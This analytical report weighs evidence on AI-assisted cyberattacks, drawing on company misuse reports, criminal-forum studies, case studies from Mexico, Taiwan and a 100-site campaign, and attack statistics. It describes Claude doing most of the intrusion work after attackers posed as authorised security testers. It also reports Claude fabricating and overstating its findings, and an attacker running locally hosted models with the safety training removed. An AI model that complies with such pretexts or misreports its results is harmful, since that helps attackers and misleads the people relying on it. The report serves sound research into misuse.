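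OpenAI's public reports contain much less about break-ins. In October 2025 OpenAI said that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods, and that its models made them faster but gave them no new offensive capability. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is mostly about scams and covert influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) also cover influence operations. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so hackers may have used ChatGPT just as much as before.

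Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse, so they can show what some attackers have managed to do but not how often they do it. The report defines uplift as the additional harm caused with AI compared with without it, and considers speed, scale and depth. This is the right comparison, but the investigators have no group of attackers working without AI to compare against.

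The three companies agree that attackers mainly add AI to methods they already use, and that the clearest benefit is speed. Google and Anthropic also agree that some attackers moved during 2026 from asking AI for advice to having agents do the work. OpenAI's 2026 reports concentrate on other kinds of misuse, so they neither support nor contradict this. The agreement is useful, but the findings are not fully independent, because the companies exchange information and may be describing some of the same groups.

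### What criminals tell each other

Academic researchers have less reason than companies to make the threat sound impressive, and on forums they can find people who tried AI and found it useless, as well as those who attracted a company's attention. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years for words connected with AI. They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They later extended the period to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads.

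These totals count threads that matched search terms, not people using AI to attack. The terms included "model" and "prompt", which can appear in threads unrelated to AI. If the two collections are comparable, the number of matching threads rose about fourfold, from roughly 2,600 a month before the original cut-off to 11,000 a month afterwards. That rise may or may not reflect an increase in the use of AI for attacks.

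To find out what people were doing, the researchers read 3,203 threads from the original period, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. Six hundred of the 3,203 threads were sampled at random, half of them spread across topics. A language model chose the rest as being about "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary words and AI writes it. About a fifth of the model's choices were irrelevant. Hughes and colleagues found that relying on its selection alone would have been "wholly misleading", because it made AI coding look much more central to the forums than the random samples did. Like a company's banned accounts, the selection contained many genuine cases but couldn't be used to tell how common they were.

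Up to the end of 2025, the gap between talk and use was widest for "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safeguards and designed for crime. Forum members speculated about these products and asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded with them. People who claimed to have developed one such product admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The paper also cites an earlier study by Lin and colleagues of 212 criminal AI services, which found that they relied on only eight underlying systems.

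Mainstream chatbots were more useful, mainly to people who could already program. These people used chatbots instead of web searches for ordinary coding, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects. Beginners tended to do better with ready-made attack programs, which forums sell or give away. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability, and almost no discussion of AI agents running the logistics of cybercrime.

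AI had more effect on large-scale, low-profit schemes. Forum members used it to fill websites with text that would attract advertising money, run fake social media accounts and keep up conversations in romance scams. Even these uses took a lot of human work, and some people complained that AI had hurt their business. Google's AI summaries reduced visits to their websites, and some romance scammers thought they were losing potential victims to chatbots.

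A smaller study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), reached similar conclusions. According to Hughes and colleagues, it analysed 160 forum threads and found that members mainly discussed how to use mainstream models or get around their safeguards, that few had successfully adopted specialised criminal models, and that many were sceptical.

Safeguards seem to have had some effect. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Some switched to open-weight models, whose developers can't block a method once it works, but found that these models were slower, performed worse and needed expensive hardware. This was the case up to 2025, and better open-weight models would make safeguards easier to avoid.

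### Why the records disagree

Forums and company records cover different people. The Cambridge data come from forums that anyone can join, so they leave out closed gangs and government hackers, who appear prominently in the companies' reports. A small group can also be prominent in company reports but barely visible in forum data. If 100 out of 10,000 forum members used AI successfully in attacks, a forum researcher could fairly say that 99% did not, while a company that caught 50 of those 100 would have enough cases for a long and alarming report.

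The sources also record different things. An AI company sees requests and sometimes an agent's actions, but often can't see whether the attack worked. Forum members describe results, but they may boast, lie or keep a profitable method to themselves. If a beginner asked Claude for help with 16 techniques and ended up with a program that doesn't run, Anthropic's study would still count them as an attacker who used 16 techniques. The same person might appear on a forum only as someone complaining about AI.

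Much of the apparent conflict over skill may arise because attempting a task with AI is different from getting useful results. Guru and colleagues found that unskilled people attempt many technical tasks with AI, while Hughes and colleagues found that they seldom get anything useful from it. Forum evidence comes closer to measuring uplift, because members sometimes compare AI with the tools they used before, but it consists of anecdotes from people who chose to post.

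Hughes and colleagues argue that successful users are unlikely to all keep quiet, because they can make money by selling what works. On these forums, a working method usually leads to guides, paid services and customer support. The researchers found little sign of such a market for AI hacking tools. This is fairly good evidence about ordinary cybercrime, but much weaker evidence about governments or closed gangs, which have no reason to sell their methods on an open forum.

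### Do the older findings still hold?

Most of the forum evidence predates the agents that completed all of RAND's challenges in spring 2026. Additional data up to July 2026 show that forum members began to adopt Claude widely for programming in January, though mostly for general coding for illegal businesses rather than to develop attacks. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and people who completed a project often found that they couldn't make money from it. Members discussed agents more than before, largely for routine administration and running fake accounts.

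This part of the study is less reliable than the earlier part. The researchers read 575 threads for it and found 548 of them using a language model's labels, a method that had previously exaggerated the importance of AI coding. The surge in interest was probably real, because mentions of Claude across the whole collection also rose rapidly in early 2026. But the sample is a poor basis for judging how many criminals had changed their habits.

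The finding that beginners gain little is the most likely to be out of date, because it depends on what the tools can do, and RAND's agents needed only simple instructions. The argument that technical skill was never the main bottleneck in ordinary cybercrime should hold for longer. Criminals who can already buy a working attack program still have to find victims, collect the money without being caught and keep their services running. An agent that does only the technical work would save them little time, but one that also handles messages, payments and customers could save far more without needing much hacking ability.

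Technical skill matters more for attackers who go after well-defended targets, and open forums reveal little about them. Company records include such attackers, but so far they show little use of the most powerful models. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it was the illicit copying of a model's abilities.

The Cambridge data also end four months before Google's announcement about autonomous attacks. If agents are now removing an important bottleneck for ordinary criminals, the forums should begin to fill with guides to running agents and offers to sell them as a service. Hughes and colleagues had not found such a market for hacking by July 2026. Its appearance would be a clearer sign of change than another rise in threads that mention AI.

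## Attacks in which AI did much of the work

Banned accounts and forum posts rarely show whether an attack worked. Since November 2025, investigators have published several reports on individual attacks that include the outcome, details of the victims, how much of the work AI did and, in one case, the attack's approximate cost. Most of these investigators work for companies that sell AI or security products, and outsiders can't check much of their evidence.

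### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a spying operation that used its models. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. In the ten days after noticing the operation, it banned the accounts it found and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

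Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, built the system that coordinated the AI agents, and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in. In one example from the report, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. The person's share of the total time was at most about 14% in each example.

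These figures show how the work was divided between people and AI, which is different from uplift. If Claude's share would have taken 80–90% of the team's effort, handing it over would let the team take on five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because the group had to build its system and check Claude's results. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

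Security researchers complained that the report lacked technical evidence. According to *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026), an article for the national security site Lawfare, they called the report "odd" for leaving out details that would let other defenders recognise the attack, and raised the possibility that it was "made up". Maschmeyer, who studies cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, adds that a company selling AI has a reason to play up what its product can do.

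Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and some victims, who could check it privately. It also admits that Claude fabricated results and that the attackers got past its safeguards by claiming to be doing defensive testing. A company inventing a flattering story would probably have left out those details. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have invented the whole account, but it is still the only source for the 80–90% figure.

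### Mexican government systems

Researchers at the startup Gambit Security were trying out new ways to observe hackers online when they came across publicly exposed records of an attack, including long conversations with Claude, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and hit nine Mexican government organisations, according to VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit held back its full report until April to give the organisations time to respond.

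The targets included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and Monterrey's water utility, according to ThePrint. Gambit says the attacker took about 195 million records, or 150 gigabytes. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so many people must appear more than once. SOCRadar reports that the exposed data included sensitive details about victims of domestic violence. The tax authority and the electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media, though they have as much reason to deny it as Gambit, a security startup, has to publicise it.

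Claude at first warned the attacker about malicious intent, but complied after the attacker claimed to have permission to look for security flaws. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* reports that Claude then ran about 75% of the remote commands, and that outdated security contributed significantly to the attack's success. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Maschmeyer reports that the work took more than 1,000 separate prompts, so someone was steering it closely.

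Gambit's 75% can't be compared with Anthropic's 80–90%, because Gambit's figure is a share of commands and Anthropic's is a share of effort. A share of commands can overstate AI's contribution. For example, if an agent runs 99 commands that fail and a person then runs the one that works, AI has run 99% of the commands.

Claims that an attack was autonomous are just as hard to settle. In July 2026 attackers used AI agents against Taiwan's government. Over four days they mapped 21 systems, cracked 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records, according to Dream, the Israeli AI company that discovered the attack. ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) quotes one expert who believed it was the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government. In the same article, Taiwan's digital ministry calls it a "hybrid approach" that combined AI agents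 with conventional operations. Many of the security professionals in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI assisted cyberattack on government systems* also did not call it fully autonomous.

### A hundred companies for about $5,000

Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reported on 19 October that a security researcher had spent a couple of weeks watching a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies. The research came from a firm called NorForge. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reported that the hacker's agents had tried more than 1,200 sites, mainly online shops, since 25 September.

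Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports the researchers' estimate that the total cost was about $5,000. For the same research, Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports*, gives a cost of roughly $50 per breach, while Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives around $5 per project. These figures can both be right, because $5,000 is about $4 per attempt over 1,200 attempts and $50 per company over 100 breached companies. Roughly 8% of the attempts succeeded, if each company is counted as one site.

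Cross also reports that an intrusion took just under 23 hours on average. At that pace, 100 intrusions one after another would have taken about 96 days. The campaign was 24 days old when Reuters published, so the agents must have been working on several sites at once.

Cheaper attacks make it profitable to target victims who yield less money. If each attempt costs $4 and one in 12 succeeds, a break-in has to bring in about $50 to cover its costs. If attackers had to pay a person $100 for each attempt, with the same success rate, it would have to bring in $1,200. Criminals have long used simpler automated programs to break into many shops that share the same flaw, so NorForge's conclusion that AI agents made smaller online shops worth attacking for the first time is probably too strong. Agents may extend this kind of attack to shops that have different flaws.

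The victims' losses are much less clear than the attacker's costs. As of October, the known harm was mostly potential. Reuters could not determine whether the hacker stole any data, and Cross reports that the agents left themselves ways to return, in preparation for stealing customers' card details.

Other criminals were using the same tool, a freely available AI platform called Cairn. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three attackers had misused it.

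### Ambulance records for funeral firms

In the best-documented case, which the security company Acronis disclosed in November 2026, an attacker based in Taiwan ran a system of 12 AI agents called BOSSAI. Acronis' *BOSSAI* reports that he targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The agents got into systems or collected data at about ten of them, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). The most serious confirmed theft was of emergency dispatch records covering seven Taipei districts, which included the time, type and street-level location of each incident. The agents also found patient data from 2018 that anyone could access on a Taipei fire department platform.

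Acronis had the attacker's server, with more than 90,000 files that included his command history and the agents' conversations, so it could see what went wrong as well as what worked. One tool reported a nonexistent critical flaw at Taiwan's national disaster-response centre. The agents couldn't communicate with one another, so the attacker pasted one agent's output into another by hand. He had told the agents not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they had classified it as outside their task.

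Commercial models helped him build the system but repeatedly refused to attack anyone, so he had to use models that ran on his own machines with their safety training removed. These were less effective and made many mistakes, a trade-off also faced by the forum members who complained about open-weight models. His case is some of the clearest evidence that safeguards can slow down a real attacker.

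Police carried out raids on 12 and 13 November, and Taiwan's Investigation Bureau linked the system to three suspected hackers, although Acronis had been highly confident that it had found a single attacker. Prosecutors suspect the group of breaking into the systems of the National Fire Agency and the city of Taoyuan since April, according to a report from Taiwan's public television, *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026). The group allegedly sold details of cardiac arrests to funeral businesses, which could then reach the bereaved families before their competitors did. No court has convicted anyone, and Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) notes that nothing yet proves that the three suspects took part in all the attacks Acronis described. If the allegations are right, even 90,000 files from the attacker's server did not reveal how many people were involved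 or why they wanted the data.

Funeral firms in Taiwan had bought such data before, and those earlier cases come close to showing what they could get without AI. In 2025 the Investigation Bureau (調查局) announced that a hacker working for several funeral firms had been taking live dispatch information for more than four years, eventually from 21 counties and cities. Its announcement doesn't mention AI. According to Focus Taiwan, investigators estimated that each firm gained five to ten extra funerals a month, and staff reportedly sometimes arrived before the ambulance. Focus Taiwan's *New Taipei firefighters indicted over bribes, leaks to funeral firms* (2025) reports charges against ten firefighters who allegedly leaked emergency cases for a total of about $40,000 in bribes. The group arrested in 2026 had also bought a radio that picked up ambulance communications directly.

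### Efficiency and effectiveness

Maschmeyer argues in Lawfare that "efficiency does not equal effectiveness". He sees undeniable evidence that AI makes attackers more efficient, especially those with few resources, by letting them do more, faster, with fewer people. He sees little evidence that it makes them more effective, which would mean more reliably getting into the chosen system, making it do what they want, avoiding detection and advancing their goals.

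He attributes this to attackers' dependence on deception and defenders' dependence on detection. Language models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, which helps defenders, but bad at the original and cunning work that the hardest attacks require. He therefore expects AI to help attackers least when governments attack large, well-defended organisations, and most when small groups attack weak targets. He expects cybercrime to receive "a major boost".

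Greater efficiency can do a lot of harm even if each attempt is less likely to succeed, because some attackers don't care which targets they hit. Suppose an attacker has $5,000 to spend. AI agents cost $5 per target and succeed 8% of the time, while a skilled person costs $500 per target and succeeds 40% of the time. The agents can try 1,000 targets and break into 80, while the person can try ten and break into four. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry would do better with the person, but a thief who will rob any shop would have 20 times as many victims with the agents.

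The 100-site campaign fits this pattern well. A skilled person could probably have broken into any one of the sites, but would have struggled to try 1,200 sites by hand in under four weeks. No published evidence shows that any single shop suffered more than it would have in an ordinary break-in. The difference was that one attacker could reach so many shops for so little money.

The espionage campaign supports Maschmeyer's case less than he suggests. He argues that the attack failed against most of its targets, so a group that needed to break into one specific target would probably have failed. But nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a human team would have broken into. Anthropic also interrupted the campaign and reported only the successes it could confirm. His stronger argument is that the group relied almost entirely on well-known tools, which well-equipped defenders can detect. Skilled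 people could have used the same tools without AI, but they would have needed far more time or staff.

Maschmeyer acknowledges that Mexico is a harder test for his theory. His main reply is that a month earlier, a group of human hackers called Chronus took more than 15 times as much data from the Mexican government. This shows that skilled people could steal from the government without AI, but not that their attack did more harm, because the amount of data stolen is a poor measure of harm. The home addresses of a million people take up far less space than a few hours of video.

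He also places the Mexican attack at the low end of cyber conflict because the attackers were few and had limited resources. But the victims included a national tax authority, the kind of large organisation that his theory says benefits most from AI defences. If cases can be classified by the attacker when the attack succeeds and by the victim when it fails, almost no case could count against the theory. A fairer test would set the classification rule before looking at outcomes, then compare attacks on similar targets with and without AI.

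The thefts of dispatch data in Taiwan come closest to such a comparison, and they support Maschmeyer. The earlier hacker, apparently working without AI, eventually covered 21 counties and cities, while the confirmed theft with AI covered seven districts of one city. A funeral firm's offer within minutes of a death is equally unwelcome to the family whether or not AI was used to get the address. The comparison is rough, because the earlier hacker had more than four years and Acronis watched the AI system for only 12 days.

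These cases provide much less evidence about whether unskilled people can now mount such attacks. Anthropic thinks less experienced groups potentially can, but the group it caught was professional and had built its own system. Acronis compared the Taiwanese attacker's setup with the kind that many professionals try to build for themselves, so he was hardly a beginner. Cairn matters more here because others can download it, although a beginner would still have to run it and profit from the results. RAND's experiment, in which an agent needed only simple instructions to solve hacking exercises, is better evidence that the skill required is falling.

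Maschmeyer's explanation may also soon be out of date. He wrote in April 2026 that the weaknesses of language models are intrinsic and unlikely simply to disappear. In July, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were not helping a human attacker, so this was not uplift, but it showed that models could break into real systems as well as simulated ones.

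### What single cases can prove

One well-documented case can prove that something is possible. If NorForge's account of the 100-site campaign is right, one person's agents can break into a hundred companies for the price of a used car, which was reasonable to doubt before the campaign. A single case can also refute a claim that something always happens. For example, the Mexican attack shows that a model's refusal does not always stop a determined user.

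Single cases can't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic wrote that its case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". That may well be true, but it can't be established from one campaign when Anthropic could see only how Claude was used.

Generalising from these cases is even riskier because of how they were found. Gambit found conversations that the attacker had left exposed, and Acronis found a server that at first looked like a badly configured development system. Attackers who protect their records are less likely to be discovered this way, so the known cases probably include too many careless people. Careless attackers may also get more errors from their agents, or check those agents less, so more careful attackers may have fewer of the blunders that Acronis recorded.

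We also can't infer the total number of attacks from the number of published cases without knowing what share investigators discover. Five published cases would imply about ten attacks if investigators discover half of them, but about 500 if they discover 1%. As with banned accounts, published cases could also rise just because detection has improved.

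## Counts of AI attacks and totals for all attacks

Individual cases can't show how common AI attacks are, so journalists and officials use counts. Lists of attacks in which somebody noticed AI have grown very fast, but attention to AI has too. Totals for all attacks don't depend on anyone noticing AI, but they combine AI's effect with the effects of everything else that changed at the same time.

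### A ledger of reported AI attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists cyberattacks since January 2023 for which published reports state or credibly suggest that the attackers used AI. It had 289 entries on 17 November 2026. Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, built the list over a few weeks to find out how much attackers use AI and which tools they choose (*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, 2026).

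| Year | Entries | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026 (to 17 November) | 177 | 79 | 45% |

AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of the 289 entries and semi-autonomously in 67. In the other 197, it only assisted a person.

The ledger's total grew more than fivefold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. At the pace so far, 2026 would end with about 200 entries, 2.5 times as many as 2025. This growth is fast but not a jump, since the yearly growth rate has been falling. Entries in which AI did attack work rose more sharply, from 13 to 79, and account for about two-thirds of the ledger's growth in 2026.

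Miessler grades each entry by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI, not by whether AI helped them. An entry is "confirmed" (146 entries) if the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. It is "strong" (110) if a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code style. It is "suspected" (33) if the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

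Only 57 entries have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. An entry can therefore be graded as confirmed based on a single company's report, and that company is often the only one that could see what the attacker typed.

The ledger also counts deepfake fraud as an attack. All five entries for 2023 involve faked faces or voices, as do at least ten of the 27 for 2024. One is a video call in Hong Kong that targeted the engineering firm Arup. Others were only attempts, such as a call in the cloned voice of Ferrari's chief executive. Deepfake fraud can be very costly, but it provides little evidence about whether AI helps people break into computers.

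### What gets noticed

The ledger's introduction includes a warning that its counts show "what got noticed and written up". Five of the 27 entries for 2024 date from February, when OpenAI and Microsoft named five state-linked groups that had used ChatGPT. Without that disclosure, the year's total would have been 22. MIT gives a similar warning about its AI incident tracker, which applies a language model to reports that people submit to a database.

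As with banned accounts, better detection alone could produce such growth. If criminals carried out 1,000 attacks with AI every year and investigators published 3% of them in the first year, 8% in the second and 18% in the third, a ledger would show 30, 80 and 180 attacks. Those counts are almost the same as the real ledger's for 2024 to 2026.

Attention can also change the mix of reported cases. By 2026, a gang that used a chatbot to polish its e-mails was much less newsworthy than one whose agents ran the whole break-in. But this could explain the entire rise from 13 to 79 only if attacks in which AI did the work were six times as likely to become public in 2026 as in 2025. That increase seems too large, especially since Anthropic's espionage report had already drawn wide attention to such attacks in November 2025. Google and Anthropic also saw attackers handing more work to agents, so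 at least part of the rise is probably real.

Miessler's companion index lists 154 freely available programs that let AI agents carry out attacks. He found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them in real operations, and tied seven to confirmed breaches. Attackers may have used some of the others without anyone finding out, but an attack tool's existence is poor evidence that criminals have adopted it.

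### Percentages from security companies

The American security company CrowdStrike reported in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. This is one of the most quoted figures of 2026, but CrowdStrike's announcement of the report (2026) did not give the number of attacks on which it was based.

The wording refers to attacks by groups that use AI, but the groups may not have used AI in every attack. CrowdStrike seems to have counted all their attacks, judging by its figures for Punk Spider, its name for a ransomware gang that ran AI-written scripts. The gang's intrusions of all kinds rose by 134% to 198, and a chart of AI threats that features the gang also shows a 134% rise.

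Counting all attacks by groups that use AI can show a steep rise even when the total number of attacks stays the same. For example, ten gangs might each carry out 100 attacks a year. If three of them use AI in the first year and six in the second, attacks by AI-enabled gangs double from 300 to 600, even if AI made no difference to any gang.

Following the same gangs through both years would avoid this problem but introduce a bias toward busy gangs, which investigators are more likely to catch using AI because they see more of their work. If 2% of intrusions leave visible signs of AI, a gang with 200 intrusions has a 98% chance of being caught using it, while a gang with ten has an 18% chance. Gangs that had just become much busier would therefore be more likely to be labeled as AI users. Their attacks would appear to have risen after they adopted AI, even if they had grown for other reasons.

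CrowdStrike found that most attackers who took up AI carried out more attacks than the year before. We would expect this if AI made them more productive, but testing that explanation requires the growth rate for similar groups without AI. If attacks by those groups had grown by 80%, the 89% growth among attackers using AI would be little evidence that AI had an effect.

*AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) opened with a stronger claim than CrowdStrike's, that "the number of AI-enabled cyber-attacks has nearly doubled", but then gave CrowdStrike's wording.

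IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and reported that AI had enabled one in four malicious breaches. That share was 56% higher than a year earlier, according to ictbusiness.biz (2026), which would mean a rise from about 16% to 25%. Most of the AI-enabled breaches involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware.

Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. A well-written scam e-mail may come from a chatbot or from someone who writes well, and a company that has just read about AI attacks is more likely to suspect that a chatbot wrote it. IBM's figure may therefore partly measure how often victims believe AI was used.

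The AI-enabled breaches cost an average of $6 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. This doesn't show that AI made the breaches more expensive, because they were concentrated in financial services and energy, and breaches in financial services cost $6.3 million on average. Larger companies may also be better at finding signs of AI, and they lose more in any breach.

Some publications present statistics about all attacks as if they were about AI attacks. Verizon, an American telecoms company, reported in May 2026 that 31% of breaches had begun with attackers exploiting a vulnerability, whether or not they used AI. Reuters called these breaches AI-related in its headline, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026). ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, did much the same in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals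 AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

The most extreme figure came from an April 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race: When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). It attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to attackers that used AI. Two of its four authors worked at MIT and two at Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products.

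The 2,272 attacks are all the attacks they listed for eight gangs they labelled AI-enabled. As with CrowdStrike's figure, the label applied to the group, not to each attack. The share also depended heavily on a few labels. LockBit alone accounted for 815 of the attacks, so removing its label would have cut the share from 81% to 52%.

The evidence for the labels was weak. For several of the gangs, Siegel and colleagues cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025) points out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of these advisories mentions AI. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the gangs, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it was untrue that almost every major group used AI, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025).

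Miessler's ledger allows a rough check of the 80% figure. Its entries for 2023 and 2024 name only two of the eight gangs, Black Basta and FunkSec. Those two account for 8% or 9% of the recorded attacks, depending on which of the paper's two totals for Black Basta is used. Even that share would overstate AI's role, since a gang that used AI once didn't necessarily use it in every attack. The other six gangs may have used AI without anyone reporting it, but that possibility can't support a figure of 80%.

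MIT took the paper offline at the end of October 2025, leaving a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that researchers should find a way to measure it and that companies could prepare. This was a considerable retreat from the summary's claim that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

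### Breaches and ransomware payments

Totals for all attacks avoid having to decide which ones involved AI. One of the broadest is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which combines records from nearly 100 contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025. More than 22,000 of these were confirmed breaches, in which data reached an unauthorised person.

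That was the most breaches Verizon had ever examined, and a significant increase on earlier reports. But Verizon had also added contributors and begun collecting more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns and ransomware activity, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean there was more crime.

The same change can also distort percentages within the collection. Ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches, up from 44%. Suppose Verizon had recorded 10,000 breaches, 4,400 of them involving ransomware, and then added 800 more ransomware breaches by collecting gangs' announcements in bulk. Ransomware's share would rise to 48% even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

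In the data, 69% of ransomware victims did not pay, continuing a trend towards fewer payments. The median payment fell by 7%, from $150,000 to $139,875. These changes might be explained by better backups, by gangs choosing smaller victims, or by gangs losing their reputation for keeping promises, none of which is evidence about AI. Victims who refuse to pay may still lose far more than the ransom from weeks of disruption.

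CrowdStrike reported that the number of victims named on ransomware gangs' websites rose by 35% in 2025. Gangs use these sites to put pressure on victims, so they mostly name those who haven't paid. As a result, payments and published names can give very different impressions of the same change in attacks. For example:

- In the first year, gangs attack 1,000 companies and 40% pay. The gangs receive 400 payments and publish 600 names.
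- In the second year, they attack 1,300 companies and 31% pay. They receive 403 payments and publish 897 names.

Attacks rose by 30%, while payments rose by less than 1% and published names by almost 50%. Analysts who followed only payments or only published names would badly misjudge the growth in attacks.

CrowdStrike offers an explanation for part of the rise in extortion that doesn't involve AI. Gangs collect ransoms in cryptocurrency, and CrowdStrike thinks higher cryptocurrency prices increased the potential payoff. In 2025, the price of Bitcoin rose by 55% and that of Monero, which is harder to trace, by 89%.

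### How fast attackers move

CrowdStrike has a more useful series on speed, which is one aspect of scale. It tracks "breakout time", the average time criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to another one. This fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025.

Whether the latest fall was a jump depends on the assumed trend. Between 2021 and 2024 the time fell by an average of nearly 17 minutes a year. If it had kept falling by that amount, it would have been 31 minutes in 2025, so the actual figure was less than two months ahead of the trend. If it had instead kept falling by the same percentage, about 21% a year, it would have been 38 minutes, and the actual figure was about 13 months ahead.

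A constant percentage decline is the more natural assumption, because a straight-line decline would reach zero within two years. But three yearly changes make a very short trend, and the average comes from the networks one company monitors, which may change from year to year. AI may have contributed in 2025, when attackers increasingly used AI-written scripts after breaking in. It can't explain the whole decline, because breakout time was already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Attackers were also relying more on stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools, which let them move quickly without malware.

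### Serious incidents in Britain

Government counts are less affected by changes in a company's customer base. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recorded 204 "nationally significant" incidents between September 2024 and August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). The 204 were among 429 incidents that needed the agency's support.

Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* reports that the number of calls to the NCSC for support stayed the same while nationally significant attacks rose. Their share of supported incidents therefore went from about a fifth to nearly half. Either attacks became more serious or the NCSC judged more of them to be so. If AI had let criminals attack many more British organisations, calls for support should have risen too. But the NCSC counts only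 incidents that reach it, so a rise in smaller attacks could have gone unseen.

The increase is far larger than chance would produce if the incidents were unrelated, but they are often related. One flaw in widely used software, or one active gang, can cause dozens of incidents within weeks. The large attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover made the year memorable, but they added only three incidents to the count.

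Hostile governments are another competing explanation. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and could link about 75% of them to hostile states. This total isn't an update of the 204, since the categories differ. But the state-linked share shows how much British figures could change because of relations with Russia, China or Iran, whatever tools their hackers use.

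### Reported losses and insurance claims

Total financial losses come closer to measuring harm. The best-known American series is the FBI's yearly sum of losses that people and companies report to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. It covers all kinds of online crime, including investment and romance scams, so it can rise sharply without any increase in hacking. It also depends on what share of losses victims report. If victims lose $20 billion in each of two years but report 50% of it in the first and 60% in the second, recorded losses grow by 20%.

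Rare, very large thefts can dominate worldwide totals of losses. According to CrowdStrike, North Korean hackers stole $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025, the largest single financial theft ever reported. That equals the loss from 29,200 thefts of $50,000 each. A worldwide total that includes one such theft is weak evidence of whether AI made ordinary criminals more productive that year.

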